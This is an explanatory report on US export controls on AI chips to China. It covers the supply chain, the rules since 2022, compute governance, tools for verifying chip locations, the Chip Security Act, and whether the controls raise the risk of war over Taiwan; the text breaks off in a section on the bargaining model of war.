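# US export controls on AI chips: do they raise the risk of war?

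## AI chips, the US export controls and the dispute about them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid selling or sending a product abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Their stated purpose is to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. The bureau has revised the rules repeatedly, mostly to tighten them, but the Trump administration reopened part of the trade in 2025 and early 2026.

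Analysts disagree about whether the export controls make anyone safer. Some critics believe the controls raise the risk of a war between the United States and China, most likely over Taiwan, where most of the restricted chips are made.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. The best known are the H100 and H200 from Nvidia, a Californian company that began by selling graphics processors for video games. A graphics processor performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. This suits AI because nearly all the work in a large model consists of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. It also suits some military work. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions simulations of hypersonic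 missiles and nuclear weapons in the center's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

Training a large AI model takes many chips. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, with roughly 38 septillion arithmetic operations (38 followed by 24 zeros). An H100 performs at most about a quadrillion of these a second (1 followed by 15 zeros), so a single chip at full speed would have needed about 1,200 years. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s and finished in a few months. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have grown since then, and developers also need chips to run finished models for their users. The computing power used to train and run AI is called compute.

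Thousands of chips have to work on the same model, so a chip's value depends on its raw speed and on how quickly it can exchange data with other chips and fetch data from memory. If either kind of data transfer is too slow, the chip sits idle. US officials have written all three properties into the export rules at different times.

### From California to Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California using specialized software, most of which comes from other American companies. The chip has about 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimeters of silicon. Nvidia owns no factory that could make it, so it sends the design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

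TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In the most advanced machines, a laser vaporizes tiny droplets of tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors direct the light onto a mask that bears the circuit pattern and then onto a silicon wafer, shrinking the pattern on the way. The light's very short wavelength allows fine detail. Only ASML sells these extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost well over $100 million each. Some of their parts, including the light source, come from the United States.

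Besides lithography machines, chipmaking requires machines that lay down thin films of material, etch them away or inspect the result, and the leading makers of those are American and Japanese. According to CSIS, a chip factory needs nearly a dozen types of machine, and as of 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together accounted for almost 90 percent of global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. Once the processor is ready, TSMC mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast and comes mainly from South Korea. Server makers then build the packaged chips into racks for data centers.

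A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that buyers cannot replace. The AI chip supply chain has several, and TSMC's chip manufacturing is the one that matters most for the question of war. By the usual estimate, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It has begun to produce AI chips in Arizona, but most of its leading factories remain in Taiwan, and it introduces its newest manufacturing processes there first.

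Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated to the island. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. A Chinese attack could therefore bring two nuclear powers into direct combat. This danger existed long before the AI industry.

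### How a control works

Chip controls start with a performance threshold, measured mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The H100 can perform roughly 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The basic limit is 4,800.

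Since 2023 the rules have also used "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a company could sell small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, that the buyer could then combine. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needs a license if its density reaches 5.92.

A chip above the threshold can still be exported if the seller gets a license, which depends largely on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, which in practice is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale. The government can therefore allow or block sales of a given chip without changing the threshold, as it did in January 2026.

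The chip rules apply to all of China. Earlier restrictions covered only military buyers, but a CSIS essay describes networks of Chinese resellers that supplied the armed forces anyway. The essay also cites Georgetown University researchers who examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020. Every AI chip purchase among them specified an American product.

Most of these chips never pass through the United States, so a rule that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to items made abroad. According to the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a foreign-made item falls under US regulations if it meets both a product test and a destination test. The product test is whether US technology, software or equipment went into making the item. For example, if a company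 in Shanghai designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs a US license to deliver a chip above the threshold, because its factory runs on American machines and software.

Chipmaking equipment has rules of its own. The chip rules are there to stop China from buying advanced chips, and the equipment rules to stop it from making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), defined the factories it had in mind by what they produce:

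- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer (a smaller number means a more advanced process);
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed, of 18 nanometers or less;
- flash storage with 128 layers or more.

Supplying such a factory in China requires a license. Applications are presumptively denied if the factory's owner is Chinese and reviewed case by case if the owner is a multinational company. American citizens and residents also need a license to help such a factory with its production. These limits do not cover older types of chip, which go into cars and household appliances.

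Equipment controls depend more on allies, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine may find a Dutch or Japanese one. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, although ASML has sold many older models there.

### The US rules since 2022

- October 2022: The first rules required licenses for advanced AI chips, for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers and for equipment that could go to advanced chip factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended its authority over foreign-made products in the same package.
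- October 2023: The 2022 threshold had caught only chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia had responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped the test of link speed and added performance density. It also required licenses for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies and covered more types of equipment.
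- December 2024: A further package, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), took aim at China's own chip production. The law firm Thompson Hine lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. The bureau also added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods.
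- January to May 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under the title Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and for the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
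- April to August 2025: Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, which stopped the sales. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.
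- May 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license wherever it is located. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters had asked whether it survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), required licenses for chips bound for data centers abroad that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

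Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that admit the H200 but exclude Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from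 exceeding those of the United States, which is a looser aim than keeping the chips out of China.

The rule also had the odd effect that a Chinese company might now get a license to install H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chip.

Chinese companies could also rent compute. A data center in a third country could lawfully buy American chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, since remote use moved no chip across a border. The November 2026 rule restricts this practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. This equals about 760 H200s, a small fraction of the cluster that Meta used in 2024. Data centers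 that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. Systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same kind of threat.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule's text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order.

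Congress may soon tighten the controls further. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, December 9, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had put three export control bills into its final version of the annual defense policy bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China illegally. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to keep a similar measure out of the defense bill.

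### The two claims

Supporters of the controls say that AI will shape military and economic power, and that China cannot build the most capable systems without large numbers of advanced chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers it critical to preserve the American lead in AI. Supporters argue that the controls protect that lead and deny the Chinese military a technology it has openly sought.

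Critics claim that the controls make war more likely, especially over Taiwan. They argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, reducing the trade and the shared dependence on Taiwan's factories that give Beijing a reason to keep the peace. They also argue that a government has less to gain from waiting if it expects to be cut off or to fall far behind in AI, and that each new restriction invites a countermeasure.

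## Compute governance and the case for controls as its main tool

Supporters of the export controls often describe them as part of compute governance, which means influencing who develops AI, and how, by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, differ widely on which policies would be desirable. Their central argument is that governments can govern compute more easily than the other inputs to AI.

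### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one developer can use at a time. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

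Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs a lot of hardware and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its data center is usually visible in satellite images. An owner could still hide the data center underground or inside another industrial site, and images of the building do not show which models run there.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, can refuse a customer or cut one off. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers, in addition to the positions TSMC and ASML hold further up the chain.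 A newcomer could not replace these firms quickly, since extreme ultraviolet lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

AI chips for data centers are also a small enough share of chip production that a government could regulate them closely without regulating phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

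Governing compute is useful partly because models trained with more compute have reliably turned out more capable. Developers have therefore paid for much more of it. The compute they used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The price of a given level of chip performance fell much more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

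### What governments can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses. One is visibility, or knowing who is developing what. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is about two and a half times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Visibility between countries may matter more. During the Cold War, American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the "missile gap" created political pressure to build more American missiles. Countries that cannot see how their rivals use compute might overestimate them in the same way.

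Allocation means influencing who gets compute. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to computers they could not otherwise afford. Governments can also make compute harder to get for particular countries. Sastry and colleagues call this "negative redistribution" and give the US export controls as their example. A government could also slow all AI developers at once by limiting how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year, which might give safety research time to catch up.

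Enforcement means making developers follow rules. A cloud company could, for instance, refuse to run a large AI system until the developer submits audit results. A more speculative idea is to build chips that start a big training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, which require more than one authorized person to act before anyone can use the weapon.

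### The argument for denying China chips

Compute governance is therefore a toolbox, and it takes a further argument to show that denying chips to China is the tool to reach for. Supporters rarely set that argument out in full, but it has four premises:

1. Frontier AI requires large numbers of the best chips.
2. The United States and a few allies control the supply of those chips.
3. Withholding them slows China down.
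4. The time gained makes AI development safer or more secure.

Sastry and colleagues and supporters of the controls in Washington, such as McGuire and the CSIS analysts, believe that frontier AI depends on compute. But a developer with weaker chips can use more of them by spending more on electricity and networking, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. A chip shortage therefore makes it hard for a developer to keep up with the leaders, but only delays when it reaches a given capability. Some dangerous systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues expect that specialized military AI will call for policies other than compute governance, which is a problem for the export controls because their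 stated purpose is military.

Hardly anyone disputes that the supply of AI chips is concentrated today, but people disagree about how long this will last. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical side of the field, the computer scientist Samar Ansari notes that export controls work only while manufacturing stays concentrated, and that the period in which governments can rely on this is getting shorter. The United States also needs its partners to keep cooperating.

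The belief that denying China chips slows its AI progress has strong support in Congress. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of a chip-tracking bill, the chairman of the House's select committee on China praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". Ansari reports that Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, has called the controls "mostly successful" at limiting the spread of cutting-edge chips. Whether this has slowed Chinese AI is a separate and more contested question.

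Supporters of the controls value the time gained for two reasons, security and safety. The security argument is that the United States and its allies are better protected if they have the strongest AI first. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the controls, describes "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" in which advanced chips are decisive or close to it. McGuire's concern for the American lead is also a security argument. The safety argument is more common among people who worry about AI itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in early 2026 that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully.

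The safety argument for export controls is the harder one to defend. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a country that slows down alone may achieve nothing if its competitors carry on. A long lead eases that problem by giving American developers time to be cautious, but nothing in the export controls requires them to be. They also race against each other, and limiting China's chip supply does little to change that. Slowing China therefore makes AI safer only if American companies or their government use the extra time for safety.

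### Denial and rules that bind everyone

Denial means using controls to keep a rival from having a capability, whatever the rival does or promises. General governance sets rules for conduct and applies them to every developer, including those in the country that writes the rules. Two questions help distinguish them: whether the restricted party can gain access by changing its behavior, and whether the rule also restricts the country that imposes it. Three examples show how the answers can vary.

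A ban on selling AI chips to China restricts buyers by country rather than by safety record, so it blocks a Chinese company with an excellent record but not an American company with a terrible one.

Suppose a government lets a developer buy or rent a large amount of compute only if the developer passes certain safety checks. If the rule covers everyone, a careful Chinese laboratory could qualify and a careless American one could fail, so the rule rewards good behavior and also binds the controlling country. If only foreign buyers have to pass the checks, the rule still rewards good behavior but leaves the controlling country free to do as it likes, which puts it somewhere between denial and general governance.

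A treaty that limits the size of training runs binds the countries that write it as much as any others, and each side accepts the limit because the other does. Such a treaty might still need export controls, since withholding chips is an obvious penalty for countries that break the limit or refuse to join. Belfield has proposed an agreement along these lines. Under such an agreement, a country's access to chips would depend on its conduct, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying.

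The present US controls most resemble the ban. China cannot get Blackwell chips by making its AI safer, and the controls do not limit what American companies may train. The January 2026 rule on the H200 looks more like the license, since it sets conditions that an exporter can meet, but none of them concerns how safely the buyer develops AI.

Governments rely on export controls for a practical reason as well as a political one. A government can enforce a ban if it knows who the buyer is. A license tied to safety requires it to know what the buyer does with the chips afterward, and a treaty requires each side to check the other. A ban is cruder than either, but current technology supports it best. Sastry and colleagues explain that export controls single out countries and organizations because governments cannot yet reliably monitor how people use chips.

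### The cautions in the theory itself

Sastry and colleagues cite the US controls as evidence that compute governance already exists, but they do not recommend the controls and say they do not mean to suggest that current policy is "wise or effective". They warn that broad denial can worsen geopolitical tensions, give the targeted country more reason to make its own chips, prevent useful applications there and concentrate power in the countries that have compute. It also reduces the revenue of chip companies in democracies, and it can make researchers think that governments are targeting them for their background, when the concern is supposed to be harmful uses.

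One of these warnings is that heavy use of chip denial could undermine a condition the theory depends on, a supply concentrated in a few friendly countries. China could respond by building a supply chain without American involvement, which Sastry and colleagues consider very difficult but possible over time. The United States would then lose its ability to exclude Chinese developers and find it harder to use chips to govern AI elsewhere. The two countries would also depend less on each other. Some critics quoted by Sastry and colleagues therefore think that Washington acted too early and should have kept China reliant on foreign chips.

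But Gregory Allen of CSIS has pointed out that China was working toward independence long before October 2022. The objection therefore counts only to the extent that the controls sped up that work.

As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues also suggest that governments leave consumer hardware alone, use compute controls only against harms too large to put right afterward, and review their thresholds at least once a year. The frequent changes to the US rules since 2022 show how quickly a threshold can go out of date. Sastry and colleagues also propose replacing broad denial, where possible, with limits on specific uses, which would require better ways of checking what happens to a chip after its sale.

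### What the controls assume and what anyone can check

According to Ansari, the controls depend on several conditions that they do not themselves create. Someone must be able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and for what, and to detect diversion through other countries. Restricted companies must also be unable to get the same compute by renting it or by combining weaker chips. The controls require people to tell the truth on license applications, under threat of prosecution.

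Prosecutors have found some large schemes this way. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Business Times reported that US authorities also allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped get Nvidia products to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nobody knows how many similar schemes went unnoticed.

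Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware and rated how close each is to practical use. The table lists some of them.

| Method | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who rented how much compute | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Confirm that chips are where the owner says | Deployable now |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
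| Chip registry | Record each chip's owners from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Confirm how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | Stop a chip whose license has expired | Needs research and development |
| Multiparty control | Block a training run until several parties approve | Speculative |

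Even the methods in use today have gaps. A cloud company's records cover only its own customers, so a developer could split its work among several companies and keep each share small. In one set of tests, software recognized AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but no one in those tests was trying to fool it. Electricity meters can reveal a big computing facility, but they cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation.

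The methods that would help most with a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated. The H100 has security features that could let its owner prove what software is running, but they do not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands. Ansari thinks the goal should be hardware that shows clear signs of tampering, like the equipment nuclear inspectors rely on, because no chip will withstand every attack by a government that possesses it.

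### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are one of the more practical ways to narrow the gap. In the version that Ansari rates as near-term, a trusted server sends a chip a random message. The chip returns a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore receives the response within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

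The whole system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, according to research that Ansari cites. It could run on secure hardware that the H100 already has. But somebody would have to investigate any chip that stopped responding, because it might be in China, broken or switched off. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. It would help detect a server smuggled from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese developer using the same server over the internet while it is still in Malaysia.

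The Chip Security Act would require exporters to adopt such checks or something similar. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

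The committee's 2026 version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must reliably detect illegal diversion, as far as is practicable with available techniques, but companies would not necessarily have to use location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already listed alternatives, including periodic on-site audits and certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips. Another draft from August 2025, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required the mechanism to permit "location verification".

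That flexibility could weaken the law. The blogger Laiba Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date could move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not require any. How well the law works will depend largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

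The industry is divided on whether the bill is workable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). His account is consistent with the technical research, at least for simple software checks, but making checks that can resist a determined government is much harder.

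Some supporters want tracking so that the United States can export more. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, says officials currently have to choose between broad restrictions, which create demand for Chinese chips, and freer exports, which make smuggling easier. If officials could see where the chips are, they could approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia and still catch diversion. But the same information could equally support tighter restrictions.

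Congress has also considered less technical ways to enforce the controls. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

The Chip Security Act is one of the three export control bills in the pending defense policy bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House Republicans released the final text on December 8, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would make the Commerce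 Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which location checks cannot police.

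## What "counterproductive" and "conflict risk" mean

Critics make three charges against the export controls. The first is that they are ineffective, meaning they fail to slow China. The second is that they slow China but harm American companies or alliances more than the delay is worth. The third is that they are counterproductive, meaning they worsen what they were meant to improve. The US government justifies the chip controls on national security grounds, so the claim that they make war more likely is a charge that they are counterproductive.

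### Three charges that need different evidence

Lawfare's *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* argues that the controls are ineffective, concluding that Washington has started a fight it "seems destined to lose". Testing this claim would require comparing China's chips and AI models with those it would have had without the controls.

RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) accepts the aim of protecting American technology but objects to the cost, warning that broad restrictions may do more harm than good. The size of that harm is disputed. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, includes a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that American makers of chipmaking equipment had two of their best years ever under the controls, because customers elsewhere made up for lost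 Chinese sales.

Whether a cost is too high also depends on what security is worth. In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, the Harvard economists Alekseev and Lin (2025) inferred from military budgets that the US government values winning a conflict with China at about 2.5 times annual US economic output. The figure is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stockpiles. If it is roughly right, even a small improvement in the odds of winning would outweigh Nvidia's lost sales. But their model takes the probability of conflict as given. It can show whether a control would help the United States win a war, but not whether the same control would also make war more likely.

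"Counterproductive" means little until the critic names the aim, and neither of the two arguments below is about war. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* uses the word for harm to American technological leadership, which occurs when other countries respond to controls by inventing replacements. Steinfeld's 2025 law journal article, *Chips, China and Choke Points*, takes the government's goals as given and calls its actions "in many ways actively counterproductive" to them. Steinfeld argues that the controls hamper American firms where they are strongest and give Chinese firms more reason to invest in their own technology, but grants that the controls appear to have hit China's chip industry hard.

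Rakesh Kumar made all three charges in Fortune (2022), about a week before the October 2022 rules. He predicted that China would turn to other suppliers or learn to build advanced chips, that the American chip industry would suffer, and that Beijing might even consider open conflict over Taiwan to secure its chip supply. The first prediction is hard to reconcile with the third, because China has little need to fight for Taiwan's factories if it can buy chips from someone else.

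### How a control can succeed and still raise the risk

The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) judges that the controls have constrained Chinese AI development. Critics warn that if the controls work as intended, China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan and less to gain from waiting. A large American lead that depends on Taiwanese factories also makes those factories a more tempting target. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, warn that by taking Taiwan, China could erase America's best hope of keeping its edge in AI.

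All three dangers grow as the controls become more effective. But more effective controls could also make war less likely, since a government whose armed forces have worse technology has less hope of winning. Evidence that the controls slow China therefore doesn't show whether they raise or lower the risk of war.

Critics also cannot consistently claim both that the controls have failed to slow China and that, in the same years, they have left China so far behind that it might attack. They could argue that China falls behind at first and becomes independent later, but then they need to give dates.

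### Kinds of conflict

People who warn of "conflict" with China may mean any of five things:

- Economic retaliation: China withholds something the United States needs. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, says that Beijing's export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, "spooked" Washington into a truce over technology.
- Cyberattack or sabotage: one side breaks into the other's networks or damages its data centers or undersea cables, usually in a way that it can deny.
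- Blockade: Chinese ships and aircraft stop some or all traffic to Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its fuel, so its chip factories might shut down without a single soldier landing.
- Invasion: Chinese forces try to take the island.
- War between the United States and China: their armed forces fight each other, with the possibility of nuclear escalation.

Conflict risk is the chance of armed conflict over a stated period, compared with what it would be without the controls. It covers a blockade, an invasion and a US–China war. It excludes economic retaliation and most cyberattacks, though these matter if they lead to armed conflict.

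A Chinese attack on Taiwan would not necessarily lead to a US–China war, because the United States might stay out. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that neither a blockade nor a long invasion would justify the risk of fighting China. A policy can lower the risk of an attack while raising the risk of a US–China war. In an invented example, China has a 10 percent chance of attacking Taiwan within a decade and the United States has a 50 percent chance of joining the war, so the chance of a US–China war over Taiwan is 5 percent. If a policy cuts the chance of an attack to 8 percent but raises the chance that the United States joins to 75 percent, the chance of a US–China war rises to 6 percent.

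China also pressures Taiwan in ways that stop short of all this. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), Chinese military aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, the unofficial boundary, 22 times in 2020 and 1,472 times in 2024. Over the same years, the number of people charged with spying on Taiwan for China rose from 6 to 64. Such pressure could lead to an accidental clash, but more flights do not necessarily mean a higher chance of invasion.

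### Compared with what, and over how long?

Those flights also show why a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the controls' effect. The crossings multiplied around the time the chip rules appeared, but they had already jumped two months earlier, in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The right comparison is with what would have happened over the same years without the controls, which nobody can observe.

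The controls can also be compared with more than one alternative. The United States could have had no chip controls on China, or kept the older rules that covered only military buyers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose views ICLE summarizes, would tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment and drop those on finished chips. China would then keep buying from TSMC and have a harder time replacing it. A critic who thinks the present controls weaken China's dependence on Taiwan might therefore support Thompson's version. Current policy lies in between, since the United States now lets Chinese companies buy the H200 but not Nvidia's strongest chips.

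Lifting the controls now would also differ from never having imposed them. Chinese companies and officials have spent years preparing to do without American technology, and they would have reason to fear that a later president would bring the controls back. ICLE points out that once China can make state-of-the-art chips, it may be impossible to restore its dependence on Taiwan.

The period considered matters because the effects arrive at different speeds. A ban on chip sales reduces supply within months, but building a domestic chip industry takes many years. ICLE therefore thinks the case for the controls depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. If that takes two or three years, China will be short of chips when it happens. If it takes ten or more, China may have its own supply by then, and the controls may mainly have sped up its independence. Loosening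 the controls could likewise look good at first and bad later. Bresnick fears that the Trump administration is giving up long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

Whether controls raise or lower the risk of war can depend on the number of years counted, as another invented example shows. Suppose the chance of war without controls is 1 percent every year. With controls, it is 0.5 percent in each of the first two years, while China is short of chips, and 1.5 percent a year after that, when China depends less on trade. The controls then cut the risk from about 2 percent to 1 percent over two years, but raise it from about 18 percent to 25 percent over twenty.

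### The bargaining model of war

A simple theory of why wars happen helps explain how one policy can have opposite effects. War is expensive, so if both governments could foresee how it would end, they would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains their failure to do so as a breakdown in bargaining, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) develops this explanation further.

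The numbers in this example are invented. China and the United States are in dispute over a prize worth 100. China would win a war with a probability of 0.5, and the war would cost it 30 whether it won or lost. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to China on average, and China will accept any peaceful share above 20. If the United States has the same costs, it will also accept any share above 20. Every division that gives China between 20 and 80 is better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If the status quo gives China 30, neither side wants to fight.

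The controls could change China's cost of war, its chance of winning, or both:

| Situation | China's chance of winning | China's cost of war | Share China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
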